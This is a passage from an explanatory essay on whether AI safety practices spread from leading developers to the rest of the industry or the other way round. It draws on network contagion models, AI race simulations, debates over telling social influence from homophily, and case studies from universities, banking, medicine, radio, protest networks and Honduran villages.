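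Simulations on larger networks also give conflicting results about whether the core or the periphery has greater reach. *Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions* (2026) found that wide spread was much more likely when it started with highly connected members, although some of those attempts failed and some that began in the periphery succeeded. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) found that when people wait for a certain share of their contacts to adopt a practice first, raising that share reverses the flow, so that practices move from periphery to core. The reversal did not occur when people waited for a fixed number of contacts.

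The periphery in that study was tight-knit, so its members could encourage one another before the practice reached the core. The smaller developers in the example have no ties to one another, so they can't do this. If small AI companies and outside researchers work together closely, they may be better able to start a costly practice than the example suggests, though they would then be less of a periphery in the strict sense.

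How far a practice spreads can also change abruptly. *Core-periphery structure induces double phase transitions in information cascades* (2026) showed that threshold-based spread on core-periphery networks can come in two jumps, depending on how the links are divided between core and periphery. A practice that spreads quickly through part of the industry and then stops may need conditions to change again before it reaches the rest.

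In the table, the developers that start a practice never give it up. *Network Threshold Games* (2024) allows early adopters to abandon a practice, and finds that lasting adoption depends on groups whose members are sufficiently connected to one another. Suppose each of the nine developers keeps a practice only while at least two of its contacts have it. Only A, B and C can then sustain it, since each is connected to the other two. A1 and A2 might persuade A to adopt the practice, but they would drop it themselves because each has only one contact. Agreement within the core may therefore matter even more for keeping a costly practice than for starting one.

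### A race on an uneven network

These models take developers' willingness to copy one another as given. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) derives it from competition. Each developer in its model is either always safe or always unsafe, and races against each of its contacts separately. Safe developers pay a cost in each round and advance more slowly. Unsafe developers may lose a round's market income if someone exposes them, and a disaster may wipe out all their gains. The first developer to finish wins a large prize, and rivals that tie share it.

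One of their main settings has a prize of 10,000 for completing 100 steps. Unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast and face a 50% risk of disaster. A developer's average score per round against one rival is then roughly:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 51 | 2 |
| Unsafe developer | 76 | 38 |

A developer scores higher by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but two safe developers score higher than two unsafe ones. After each round, a randomly chosen developer compares its total score with that of a random contact. The further ahead the contact is, the more likely the developer is to copy the contact.

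Cimpeanu and colleagues ran the race on several kinds of network. Unsafe development prevailed in this dilemma when all developers were connected to each other, and also on a grid where each had four neighbours. It was much less common on scale-free networks, where most developers have few ties and a few hubs have very many. These networks had 1,000 developers with an average of four ties each. The hubs led the shift towards safety, and the effect was stronger when developers' contacts were also connected to each other.

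The scores may explain this. Developers tend to copy a successful hub, so a safe hub soon has safe rivals and scores about 51 against each. An unsafe hub's rivals become unsafe too, which cuts its score against each from 76 to 38.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently safe, starting with those that had the most ties. Safety rose sharply as they converted these hubs, rose less as they converted moderately connected developers, and then levelled off. There was no sharp rise when they converted the same developers in the opposite order. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, includes a supplementary test in which everyone had ties to everyone else and 10% of developers were made permanently safe. Those developers had very little effect on the others.

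In a race of a million steps, the prize was so distant that income in each round mattered more, and hubs preferred unsafe development. Yet making only the largest hub, one developer in 1,000, permanently safe usually made the entire population safe. This also happened when the risk was low enough that faster, unsafe development was better for society in the model. A dominant hub could therefore spread excessive caution as well as useful caution.

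This apparently strong evidence that a leading company can make its competitors safer depends heavily on how the model adds up success. A safe developer with 20 safe contacts scores 1,020 in the 100-step race, while one with two safe contacts scores 102 because it takes part in fewer races. Dividing each score by the number of contacts gives both developers 51. When Cimpeanu and colleagues scored developers this way, the results were close to those for networks without hubs. The hubs' influence in the model therefore comes from their higher total scores. A real company with many contacts would have this advantage only if its contacts made it visibly more successful and other companies credited its safety practices for some of that success.

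Several other assumptions also favour the hubs or simplify what developers do:

- Developers copy only the rivals they race against. The model has no place for an outside evaluator that shares methods with companies without competing with them.
- Developers copy what a rival really does. A real company may be able to read a rival's safety policy but not check whether the rival follows it.
- A permanently safe hub keeps all its ties however badly it does, whereas a real company that fell far behind might lose staff, investors and attention.

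The size and shape of the network are assumptions too. Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure what the real network of AI developers looks like, and the few companies that lead the industry may not behave like hubs in a network of 1,000. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) says that existing models mostly assume a winner-takes-all race, but argues that AI development need not be one if institutions favour cooperation, for example through groups of laboratories that share safety benchmarks.

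Fixed strategies may be the least realistic assumption, because people respond to what their rivals do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants play a similar race. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 but added to that player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the planned comparison, behaviour did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% maximums. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the most robust predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one.

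Players who were further ahead also seemed less likely to turn unsafe after a round in which both had played safe, although this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. If companies react the same way, those furthest behind may be the least willing to copy a leader's caution, and one company's decision to cut corners could spread along the same ties as its safety practices.

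## How to tell influence from similarity and shared pressure

The models described so far use a rule for how developers influence one another to predict where a practice ends up. Anyone studying real developers has to work backwards, inferring influence from a record of who adopted what and when. Suppose developer A begins testing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and developer B begins running the same test six months later. A influenced B only if B would have been less likely to adopt the test, or would have adopted it later, without A's example, and the two dates aren't enough to establish that.

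### Other reasons to adopt the same test

A and B may already have been alike. Suppose their founders once worked together and share a fear of biological weapons. That fear could explain both why the companies exchange staff and why each runs the test. This is homophily, the tendency of similar people or organizations to have ties, and it can make B seem to follow A when both are acting on the same belief. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, whose recent injuries lead them to become friends and also change their weight. Someone who didn't know about the injuries might think one friend's weight had affected the other's.

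A common cause is an outside pressure that leads several developers to adopt the same practice without copying one another. If a government got companies A and B to pledge to test for biological risks, A might start first only because it had more staff.

The companies might also invent the test independently. Researchers at both may read the same published work on how much models know about viruses, and each team may decide that this test is the obvious next step. This could happen without any tie between the companies or any outside pressure.

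Even the order of events can mislead, because the recorded dates are often announcement dates. B may have started work on the test first but announced it after A did. A may even have hurried its announcement after hearing about B's work, in which case B influenced A.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates these explanations with the question parents ask about whether a child would jump off a bridge if a friend did. Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him, because they became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because the bridge is collapsing under them both. Holding Joey back would help keep Ian from jumping only if Joey influences Ian. Similarly, persuading A to adopt a test would help get B to adopt it only if A influences B.

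### The reflection problem

Influence is even harder to identify when everyone in a group can influence everyone else. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, calls this the reflection problem and compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. Someone who knew nothing about optics or human behaviour could not tell, however long they watched, whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

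Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, distinguishes three reasons why members of a group behave alike. In the case of developers that all test their models for a long time, they are:

- **Endogenous interactions:** each developer tests for longer because the others do.
- **Contextual interactions:** each developer tests for longer because of what the others are like, for example because they build risky models, however long they test them.
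- **Correlated effects:** the developers have similar models or face the same rules.

Only endogenous interactions, in which developers respond to each other's behavior, create feedback. If a government paid one developer to test for longer, the others would test for longer too, which would encourage the first to test for even longer.

Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, analyses a simple model of this kind of influence. Leaving out random variation, it is

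y = βm + γz

Here y is the number of weeks a developer tests a model, m is the average of y for its group, and z is a score for how risky its model is. β measures how strongly the group's behaviour affects the developer, and γ measures the effect of its own model's risk. Averaging over the group gives m = γz̄ / (1 − β), where z̄ is the group's average risk score.

Suppose every developer in one group has a risk score of 2 and tests for 4 weeks, while every developer in another has a score of 4 and tests for 8 weeks. Setting β = 0 and γ = 2 fits both groups perfectly, and means that developers ignore one another and test for two weeks per point of risk. Setting β = 0.5 and γ = 1 also fits perfectly, but means that half of each developer's testing time comes from the group's example. More groups like these would not help decide between the two explanations.

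Differences within a group can help, but they may not separate influence from contextual interactions. Suppose a third group contains equal numbers of developers with risk scores of 1 and 3. Without influence, they would test for 2 and 6 weeks. With β = 0.5, influence would bring them closer together, to 3 and 5 weeks. Contextual interactions could produce the same result if each developer tested for one week per point of its own risk and one week per point of the group's average risk. A researcher who found these numbers could not tell whether developers were responding to their rivals' testing or to how dangerous their rivals' models were.

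The model also requires the researcher to know which group each developer compares itself with. Manski showed that a researcher who doesn't know this can't work it out from behaviour alone, and can't establish whether there is any social influence. Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the reflection problem can be solved if members respond to several groups, because a model can then include effects between groups as well as within them. Applying this to AI developers would still require knowing which companies each one watches, and many such ties are hidden from outsiders.

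### Christakis and Fowler's directional test

Ties that run only one way might help to separate influence from a common cause. *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years* (Christakis and Fowler, 2007) draws on data from 12,067 people in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running health study in Massachusetts. Framingham staff had asked participants to name a close friend who would know where to find them. Some of those friends were also participants, so Christakis and Fowler could follow the weight of both people.

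They reasoned that people esteem those they name as friends and may want to imitate them, but the feeling may not be mutual. If influence is real, the named friend should therefore affect the namer more than the reverse. A common cause, such as a new fast-food restaurant, should affect both friends regardless of who named whom.

"The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years" estimated how much a person's chance of becoming obese rose when a friend became obese. The estimate adjusted for the person's age, sex, education and earlier obesity, and for whether the friend had already been obese at the previous examination.

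| Who named whom | Increase in the person's chance of obesity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each named the other | 171% | 59% to 326% |
| The person named the friend | 57% | 6% to 123% |
| Only the friend named the person | 13% | about −28% to 68% |

For the last group, Christakis and Fowler reported in the main text only that they found no statistically meaningful relationship. The figures in that row come from Lyons's (2010) critique of their work, *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis*.

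The same test would suit AI developers whose ties run mainly one way. If a small company studies a leading developer's safety documents but the leading developer never looks at the small company's, influence should make the leader's adoption of a practice a better predictor of the small company's later adoption than the reverse.

### Objections to the test

Lyons objects that the estimates are too uncertain to show a difference between the two directions. Each estimate, 57% for named friends and 13% for the reverse direction, falls within the other's interval. If we treat the two estimates as independent, they differ by about 1.1 standard errors, and researchers usually want about 2 before ruling out chance. The gap between mutual friendships and the reverse direction is clearer, at about 2.6 standard errors, but mutual friends may simply have more in common.

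Christakis and Fowler tried to control for similarity by including the friend's earlier obesity in their model. Lyons replies that this did not work, because the estimated effects of the friend's earlier and current obesity were about equal in size and opposite in direction. If the earlier measurement captured similarity, similarity would have to push friends' weights in opposite directions.

Shalizi and Thomas explain why such adjustments fail in general. Suppose hidden concern about biological weapons affects both which developers form ties and which adopt the test. A's adoption suggests that A is concerned, and the tie between A and B suggests that B probably is too, which makes B likely to adopt. A's past behaviour therefore predicts B's future behaviour even if A has no influence. Adjusting for B's own past behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because that behaviour reveals only part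 of B's concern.

Researchers can separate influence from similarity without strong assumptions only if they measure the hidden traits that affect adoption, or those that affect who has ties to whom. This is hard even with rich data. One study compared users of an instant-messaging service who matched on 46 characteristics, but Shalizi and Thomas point out that some of what it counted as influence could still have come from a characteristic it didn't measure.

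### How similarity can produce an asymmetry

Lyons argues that similarity alone could produce the pattern that Christakis and Fowler found. Suppose four developers are scored on how much they worry about biological weapons, with P at 0, Q at 1, R at 3 and S at 6, and each reads the safety documents of the developer whose score is closest to its own. P and Q read each other and are 1 apart. R reads Q, which is 2 away, and S reads R, which is 3 away. If developers with closer scores behave more alike, P and Q will be the most alike, and R will resemble Q, which it reads, more than S, which reads it. This is the order Christakis and Fowler found, and in this example it arises without any developer influencing another.

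The argument works for R but not for all four developers together. The one-way pairs are R with Q and S with R. A study of all four would count each pair once from the reader's side and once from the other side, so the average distance is 2.5 either way. Similarity can therefore explain why mutual ties look strongest, but an overall difference between the two one-way estimates usually needs another explanation, such as a systematic difference between those who name others and those whom others name. The two sides did not balance exactly in the Framingham research, because it analysed only one group of participants as the people whose weight might respond to a friend's.

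Shalizi and Thomas describe one way hidden similarity could produce such an overall difference. The people named must differ systematically in some hidden trait from the people who name them, and the relationship between that trait and the outcome must vary with the level of the trait.

A simulation tested this with a network of 400 people who had no influence on one another. Each person had a hidden trait between 0 and 1, and people with similar values were more likely to know each other. Each person then named one acquaintance as a friend, favoring people near the middle of the range. The trait also determined each person's starting outcome and how fast that outcome grew afterwards. The starting outcome changed steeply with the trait near the extremes and barely changed in the middle.

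Shalizi and Thomas then estimated influence in both directions, much as Christakis and Fowler had. The difference between the two estimates had the same sign in about 77% of 5,000 runs, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so an asymmetry can appear without any influence. However, the false effect of a named friend was negative in 4,010 of those runs, whereas the effects in the Framingham research were positive.

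AI developers could easily meet both conditions. Small companies that read large companies' documents differ systematically from them in money, staff and the abilities of their models. Model ability may also affect the adoption of a safety practice more at some levels than at others. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons has little point when the model is weak, but it becomes urgent once models know enough to be dangerous. Leading developers would then adopt the test first and smaller ones would adopt it as their models improved, even if none of them paid attention to the others.

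### The replies

Christakis and Fowler (2011) acknowledge in *Social Contagion Theory* that most of the confidence intervals for the different kinds of friendship overlap. They argue that the order of the estimates also matters, and that they found the same order for many behaviours and feelings in two datasets. This repetition makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a bias that affects every result in the same way.

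They also doubt that Shalizi and Thomas's two conditions hold to a large extent in real social networks. That doubt is reasonable for friends in Massachusetts, but not for companies as unequal as AI developers.

Two other pieces of research support them more directly. VanderWeele calculated how strong hidden similarity or a shared environment would have to be to explain their results away. He concluded that the effects for obesity and quitting smoking were reasonably robust, and those for happiness and loneliness somewhat less so. Critics had used apparent effects for height, acne and headaches to argue that the method finds influence where none could exist. VanderWeele found that hidden similarity and a shared environment could easily explain those effects away.

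Iwashyna and colleagues tested Christakis and Fowler's method on simulated networks in which they knew how much influence there was. The method detected influence well, even when people chose friends by a hidden trait related to the outcome, but it detected homophily poorly. Shalizi and Thomas's simulations show that the method can fail under other conditions. Neither set of simulations shows which conditions apply to a particular network.

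Both sides also cite the finding that friends who lived hundreds of miles apart were as similar in weight as those who lived close together. Christakis and Fowler take it as evidence against a shared local environment. Lyons thinks it points to homophily, since people who rarely meet have few chances to influence each other's weight.

Lee and Ogburn (2019) later raised a broader problem in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*. Standard statistical methods treat participants as independent, but people with social ties often are not. Lee and Ogburn tested for such dependence in several influential papers that used Framingham data, and concluded that some of the research, including work on peer influence, may have found false associations. The problem could be worse for AI, because there are few leading developers and the ties between them leave even less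 independent evidence.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and attribute the effects of influence to similarity. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas divided a network into two types of people, with most ties between people of the same type. Everyone started with a random choice between two options and then repeatedly copied randomly chosen contacts. After 3,000 updates, one option had become associated with one type, although type had no direct effect on anyone's choice. Similarly, companies with many safety researchers might all run a test because they copied one another, and an observer might conclude that having many safety researchers led them to run it.

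### A randomised experiment on Facebook

An experiment can avoid these problems if it randomly selects who hears about an adopter. *Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks* (Aral and Walker, 2012) describes one that used a Facebook app for sharing opinions about films. When a user did something in the app, such as rating a film, the app sent a random selection of that user's friends a notification with instructions for using it. Friends who received notifications and friends who didn't should therefore have been alike on average, even in ways that nobody had measured, and equally likely to see advertisements for the app.

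Aral and Walker separated influence from adoption that would have happened anyway by studying notifications that an app's users sent to randomly chosen friends. They compared how quickly friends adopted the app according to how many notifications they had received. Over 44 days, 7,730 users sent 41,686 notifications, and 976 of their 1.3 million friends adopted the app.

The study distinguished influential people from susceptible people, who are easily influenced. Users over 31 were 51% more influential than those under 18, and men were 49% more influential than women. Married people were the least susceptible. Women influenced men 46% more than they influenced other women, so a person's influence depended partly on who the other person was.

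Aral and Walker used these results to predict influence and susceptibility scores for 12 million Facebook users. Highly influential people tended not to be susceptible, and almost nobody was both. Influential people tended to be connected to one another, while highly susceptible people did not cluster. Influential people's friends were about as susceptible as anyone else's, so their influence did not come simply from having friends who were easy to persuade.

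This pattern resembles a core whose members influence others more than others influence them. But Aral and Walker based the scores on age, sex and relationship status, and people often befriend people like them in these ways, which could explain part of the clustering. The experiment also varied who received an automatic message about a film app that cost little to try. It did not test whether one organisation's example can persuade another to adopt an expensive practice, which may require several of its contacts to adopt the practice first.

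### Evidence to look for among AI developers

It would be hard to run such an experiment on a handful of AI companies that read one another's announcements. Manski names two other sources of evidence on social influence: people's behaviour and what they say about their reasons. He recommends asking people about their interactions because behaviour alone reveals little. But companies have an incentive to give a flattering account. A company may say it acted on its own research when it was copying a rival, or credit a respected rival for a decision it had already made.

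Shared wording in two safety documents doesn't prove that one company copied the other, since both may have used the same outside adviser's template. Even if one company did copy the leader, that doesn't prove it would have done nothing otherwise. It might have been planning a similar policy and borrowed the text to save time.

How followers respond when a leader drops a practice can provide further evidence. If they soon drop it too, they may have depended on the leader's example, but competition or a change of government may instead have pushed all of them to drop it. If they keep it, the leader may still have influenced their decision to adopt it, because followers may keep a copied practice that has proved useful or become law.

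The table compares what each explanation predicts. Homophily has no column because similar companies would either respond alike to outside pressure or reach the same answer separately. Inward influence would leave the same signs as outward influence, except that the smaller company or outside researcher would act first.

| Evidence | Outward influence | Common cause | Independent invention |
|---|---|---|---|
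| Timing | Followers begin work after learning of the leader's practice, and those with close ties to the leader tend to begin first. | Adoptions cluster around a law, summit or incident, whatever ties the companies have. | Some companies begin work before they could have known of the leader's practice. Dates may follow each company's own technical progress. |
| Wording | Later documents reuse the leader's distinctive terms, structure or even mistakes. | Documents share the language of the law or pledge. | Documents address the same problem with different terms, methods and thresholds. |
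| Stated reasons | Staff or internal records cite the leader's example, or recruits and customers who mentioned it. | Companies cite the law, pledge or incident. | Companies cite their own research or test results, and records from the time support them. |
| Behaviour after the leader retreats | Followers that still depend on the leader's example weaken or drop the practice, and fewer new companies adopt it. | Companies keep the practice while the outside pressure lasts, and may weaken it together when the pressure ends. | Each company keeps or drops the practice for its own reasons, with no regular connection to the leader's retreat. |

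## What other fields show about cores, edges and adoption

The AI industry has too few leading developers to reveal a general pattern in how practices spread. Researchers in other fields have studied larger groups, including hundreds of university departments, dozens of health officers and villages, and millions of social media users. Some found that new ideas spread outward from the core, and others found that the edge adopted them first. The circumstances in which each happened give some idea of how safety practices might spread.

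### Research topics in computer science departments

The most detailed evidence for outward movement comes from universities. In *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) asked whether research topics reach new departments through hiring. They used records of where 5,032 professors trained and worked, covering all 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates. Eighteen of these departments had trained half of the professors.

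Morgan and colleagues followed five topics by searching for keywords in the titles of 200,476 papers by 2,583 of these professors. They counted a department as adopting a topic when one of its professors first published on it. They credited the adoption to hiring if that professor was a newcomer who had already worked on the topic, allowing up to two years after the move for earlier work to be published.

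Of the 241 adoptions found, 88 (37%) came through hiring. In 81% of those 88 cases, the topic moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one.

Coincidence alone would make some adoptions seem to come through hiring. Morgan and colleagues estimated how many by shuffling the papers' titles at random while keeping each paper's date.

| Topic | Share of adoptions through hiring | Share expected by chance |
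|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design (designing rules for auctions and similar systems) | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computation (updating a result without starting again) | 39% | 20% |
| Topic modelling (sorting documents by subject) | 35% | 23% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 34% |

The difference was statistically significant for every topic except deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. Morgan and colleagues suggest that deep learning was so popular that many professors took it up without a new colleague introducing it, though their incomplete publication data may also have missed some adoptions through hiring. If popularity is the explanation, staff moves may do little to spread a safety technique that everyone in AI is already discussing.

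The 81% figure reflects how many more people prestigious departments send out. It gives no sign that a hire from a prestigious department was more likely to bring a new topic. Only about 12% of all the professors worked at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them. The other 88% had moved down or stayed where they trained, so topics moved downward no more often than people did. The professors who moved up may have been slightly more likely to bring a new topic with them, since they accounted for up to 19% of the adoptions through hiring, but with only 88 cases, that difference may not mean much.

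Morgan and colleagues ranked departments by prestige using the order that leaves as few professors as possible moving up, so most moves will be downward almost by definition. But their ranking correlates with independent ones, such as that of *U.S. News & World Report*, so the hierarchy is unlikely to be only a product of the method.

Adoption through hiring is also a weaker form of influence than it sounds. The newcomer who keeps publishing on quantum computing is the adopter, even if no colleague joins in. The department may have hired them because it had already decided to enter the field. Similarly, an AI company that recruits a safety researcher from a competitor could gain a research project without changing how anyone else there works.

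The remaining 153 adoptions, or 63%, came from professors who already worked at the department. The study did not trace whether they picked up the topic from papers by a prestigious university, a less prestigious one, or neither.

### Prestige against quality

Morgan and colleagues then simulated how far an idea would travel if it spread only through hiring. The idea starts at one department. Each department that adopts it has one chance per link to pass it to a department that employs one of its graduates, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. They treat *p* as the quality of the idea.

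Ideas with a high *p* usually spread widely wherever they started, but ideas with a low *p* did so only from prestigious departments. Morgan and colleagues fitted a formula to this trade-off. If *d* is a department's place in the ranking, from 0.1 for the most prestigious tenth to 0.9 for the second-lowest, then two ideas travel about equally far when they have the same value of

p* = −p / log(1 − d)

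By this formula, to reach as many departments as an idea from the top decile, an idea from the fifth decile needs a *p* about 6.6 times as high, and one from the ninth decile needs a *p* about 22 times as high. Even an idea from the ninth decile that passed along every link (*p* = 1) would spread only about as far as one from the top decile with a *p* just under 0.05. If the AI industry worked this way, a mediocre safety test from a leading company could become far more common than an excellent one from a small company.

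This result is partly built into the simulation, because an idea can move only from the university that trained someone to the one that hired them. Morgan and colleagues relaxed this restriction by giving each adopting department a chance to pass the idea to a random department that its hiring links couldn't reach. This helped ideas from the least prestigious departments a little, but ideas from the most prestigious ones kept a strong advantage.

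For safety practices, the model's more important assumption is that a single contact is enough to pass on an idea, as in a simple contagion. That is reasonable for a research topic, which one professor can pursue alone, but less so for a practice that delays a product and needs a whole company's agreement.

### Copying prestigious firms

Research on a large bank gives better evidence of how much ties matter. *Learning by Example* (Strang, 2010) followed 21 teams of managers whom the bank sent to observe other companies and recommend changes. *Who Does an Elite Organization Emulate?* (Still and Strang, 2009) found that the teams disproportionately visited prestigious firms and firms linked to the bank by executives who had moved between them. Both kinds of firm were also highly influential once the teams had visited.

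The bank therefore gave prestigious firms more attention and also took more from what it saw there. In interviews and surveys for *In search of the Èlite* (Strang and Still, 2004), managers on its benchmarking teams described their work as solving problems and learning from success stories, not as copying for its own sake. But their accounts also showed close attention to prestigious firms, not only to the best performers.

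The bank was itself an elite organisation, so this is evidence of influence within a core. Organisations further out may choose other models. Labianca, Fairbank and colleagues found in *Emulation in Academia* that the leaders of American colleges and universities tended to emulate institutions similar to their own, although reputation and image also affected the choice. A small AI developer that followed this pattern would emulate a respected company of about its own size and might pay little attention to much larger ones.

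Even if everyone copies prestigious firms, new practices will spread outward only if those firms introduce them. We have some reason to doubt that they do, because organisations at the centre of an established field have been shaped by its customs and often benefit from them. Greenwood and Suddaby (2006), in *Institutional entrepreneurship in mature fields*, studied an important exception, in which the five largest accounting firms introduced a new form of organisation that combined accounting with other professions in a single firm.

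In *Theorizing Change*, Greenwood, Suddaby and Hinings (2002) argued that professional associations played a significant part in legitimating a new form of accounting firm in Alberta, Canada. The associations explained what was wrong with existing firms, presented the new form as a solution, and endorsed innovations that had begun locally. Large firms changed first and smaller ones followed, so someone who looked only at the order of adoption would miss the associations' role.

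The accounting firms' innovation also gave them more services to sell, so it is a good precedent for AI safety practices that improve a product but a poor one for practices that restrict what a company can release.

### Risky innovations and marginal adopters

Studies of medicine suggest that the kind of innovation can determine who adopts it first. Coleman, Katz and Menzel studied how doctors took up a new drug, and found that the doctors named most often by their colleagues adopted it substantially earlier. Other researchers had described the first adopters of innovations as outsiders who cared little about local norms.

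*The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) describes a 1970 study of public health programmes in which the sociologist Marshall Becker tried to reconcile these findings. Central figures were the first to adopt a programme when it seemed relatively safe and uncontroversial, as the drug had seemed, and marginal figures were first when it did not. Becker thought this was because central figures were keener to protect their professional reputations.

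Later work weakened the drug study's support for this rule. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the apparent effect of prestige on adoption was spurious. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) proposed that marketing explained the drug's spread, which would make the spread an example of common cause.

For *Predictors of Innovative Behavior Among Local Health Officers* (1969), Becker contacted all 103 local health officers in three American states, and 95 took part. Five experts rated 18 programmes by how readily officers would adopt them. Becker chose measles immunisation as an easy programme and diabetes screening as a hard one. In one state the law already required measles immunisation, so he replaced it there with fluoride treatment for teeth.

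Becker also measured how "cosmopolitan" each officer was, meaning how much the officer sought approval from the wider profession rather than the local community. More cosmopolitan officers tended to adopt both programmes earlier, but the correlation was weaker for diabetes screening (0.36) than for the easy programme (0.46). The first two adopters of diabetes screening in each state, whom Becker called pioneers, had low cosmopolitan scores. When he left them out, the correlation for diabetes screening rose to the level of the easy programme.

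This fits the idea that people outside the professional mainstream take up difficult innovations first, but the finding rests on about six people. An officer's attitude to the profession is also an imperfect measure of how many colleagues the officer had ties to. Two of Becker's other results suggest that the pioneers may have had determination and a community open to innovation in place of professional approval. Officers who were more willing to fight for their programmes tended to adopt both innovations earlier, with a stronger correlation for diabetes screening (0.40) than for the easy programme (0.31). Every pioneer of diabetes screening also gave the local community the highest possible rating for willingness to innovate. A small AI company whose customers or funders value caution might likewise try a practice that its larger rivals consider too risky.

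Granovetter points out a difficulty with any theory in which innovations start with marginal people. If they really have few contacts, it is hard to see how they could spread a risky innovation, which probably needs more early adopters than a safe one. He argues that people with many weak ties, or acquaintances in different circles, are best placed to spread it. An outside evaluator that works with several competing AI companies has such ties, while a small developer that deals with only one large company does not.

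He also cites a case in which the spread did move inward. Workers at a textile plant in the American South became ill and blamed bites from a mysterious insect. The first to fall ill were workers whom hardly anyone named as a friend. Once some better-connected workers had symptoms, the illness spread quickly through groups of friends, and the plant had to shut down.

### How fringe practices took over American radio

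Competition can also bring a practice from the edge to the centre. Leblebici and colleagues (1991) studied American radio broadcasting from 1920 to 1965. They argued that new business practices tended to come from the fringes of the industry, such as small independent stations, and that the dominant companies adopted them when competition made it hard not to. Schneiberg cites their study as a rare exception in a literature that usually attributes change to shocks from outside a field.

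A small station had less to lose from an experiment than a national network did. If the experiment attracted listeners or advertisers, larger companies could see that it worked and had a commercial reason to copy it, whatever they thought of the station that started it. Few safety practices succeed so visibly, because their benefit may be that an accident doesn't happen.

### Peripheral users in online protests

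The edge can also matter a great deal without starting anything. In *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests*, Barberá, Wang and colleagues (2015) collected 30 million tweets about the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Istanbul, mapped who had shared whose tweets among 1.9 million users, and sorted the users into layers with the k-core method.

The innermost layers had the highest share of users who had posted from the park. Most of the messages that people shared also came from these layers, so information largely flowed outward. Yet when Barberá and colleagues removed the five outermost layers, total reach, defined as users' combined number of followers, fell by slightly more than half. Outer users had about as many followers each as core users, but there were far more of them. The outermost layer contained 38% of all users, and the innermost contained 0.13%.

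The same happened in two networks from the Occupy and Spanish Indignados movements in 2012, where removing the three outermost layers cut reach by about half. But in conversations about the Academy Awards and the American minimum wage, outer users' share of the activity was at least as large as their share of the reach, and there was less sign of a core producing messages and a periphery passing them on.

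These results measure how many people could have seen a message, counting some followers more than once, not how many read it or joined a protest. Passing on a message also takes almost no effort. The closest equivalent in AI may be news of a safety practice, which many small companies, researchers and journalists could spread well beyond the leading developers' contacts without adopting the practice themselves.

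Other researchers have found that the periphery sometimes plays a more active role. *Signs of criticality in social explosions* cites work by Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues, who found that poorly connected users became so active during bursts of protest that they overshadowed the most central ones.

### Why hubs may adopt late

Centola (2020), in *Influencers, Backfire Effects and the Power of the Periphery*, argues that well-connected people are good at spreading news but often poor at starting a costly or unfamiliar practice. Besides the threshold logic that can slow down people with many contacts, Centola points to the risk of blame. If a prominent manager adopts an unproven method early and it fails, everyone knows whose mistake it was, whereas a manager who waits until the method is an industry norm shares the blame with the whole industry.

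Centola argues that well-connected people usually adopt a practice because it is already succeeding. Adoption often accelerates at about the time they join, which makes it look as if they caused the acceleration.

Centola also thinks that publicity from a prominent figure can backfire. If everyone has heard of an innovation and can see that nobody has adopted it, people may conclude that others considered it and rejected it. His example is Google Glass, computerised spectacles that became famous and then failed. By this argument, if a leading AI company loudly promoted a costly safety practice and no other company adopted it, the practice might become harder to revive. But Google Glass is only one product, and people had other reasons to reject it, so the example doesn't test his argument.

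A study of Chinese social media is stronger evidence for Centola's view. Ordinary content spread best from users with more than 100,000 connections. But these users' messages about politically charged topics or social norms seldom got past their direct contacts, while such messages from clusters of moderately connected users travelled up to five times as far. Centola and Douglas Guilbeault also compared starting points in 74 real networks and found that the most effective were groups of unremarkable members with several overlapping ties to other groups.

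The members of these clusters have too many ties to one another to count as a periphery in the strict sense, although they are not hubs.

### A trial in Honduran villages

Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence “Paradox”*, found that the structure of a social network affects how well it works to promote a health practice to popular people first. In a field trial with 5,773 participants in 32 Honduran villages, organisers promoted either chlorine for purifying water or multivitamins, and counted an adoption when someone redeemed a ticket for the product. They began with the 5% of people whom others had named most often as friends or relatives in some villages, and with people chosen at random in others.

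People redeemed about 55% of tickets for chlorine, compared with 61% to 74% for vitamins, depending on how the organisers chose the first people. Hsiao and Christakis took this to mean that people needed more encouragement from others before using chlorine. In the nine villages where the chlorine campaign began with popular people, adoption was lower the more the village's ties were concentrated on a few individuals, and the advantage of starting with popular people instead of random ones also shrank. There was no such decline for vitamins.

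The main comparison has only nine villages for each product, and their networks were not randomly assigned. People may also have simply liked chlorine less, in which case encouragement would not explain the lower demand.

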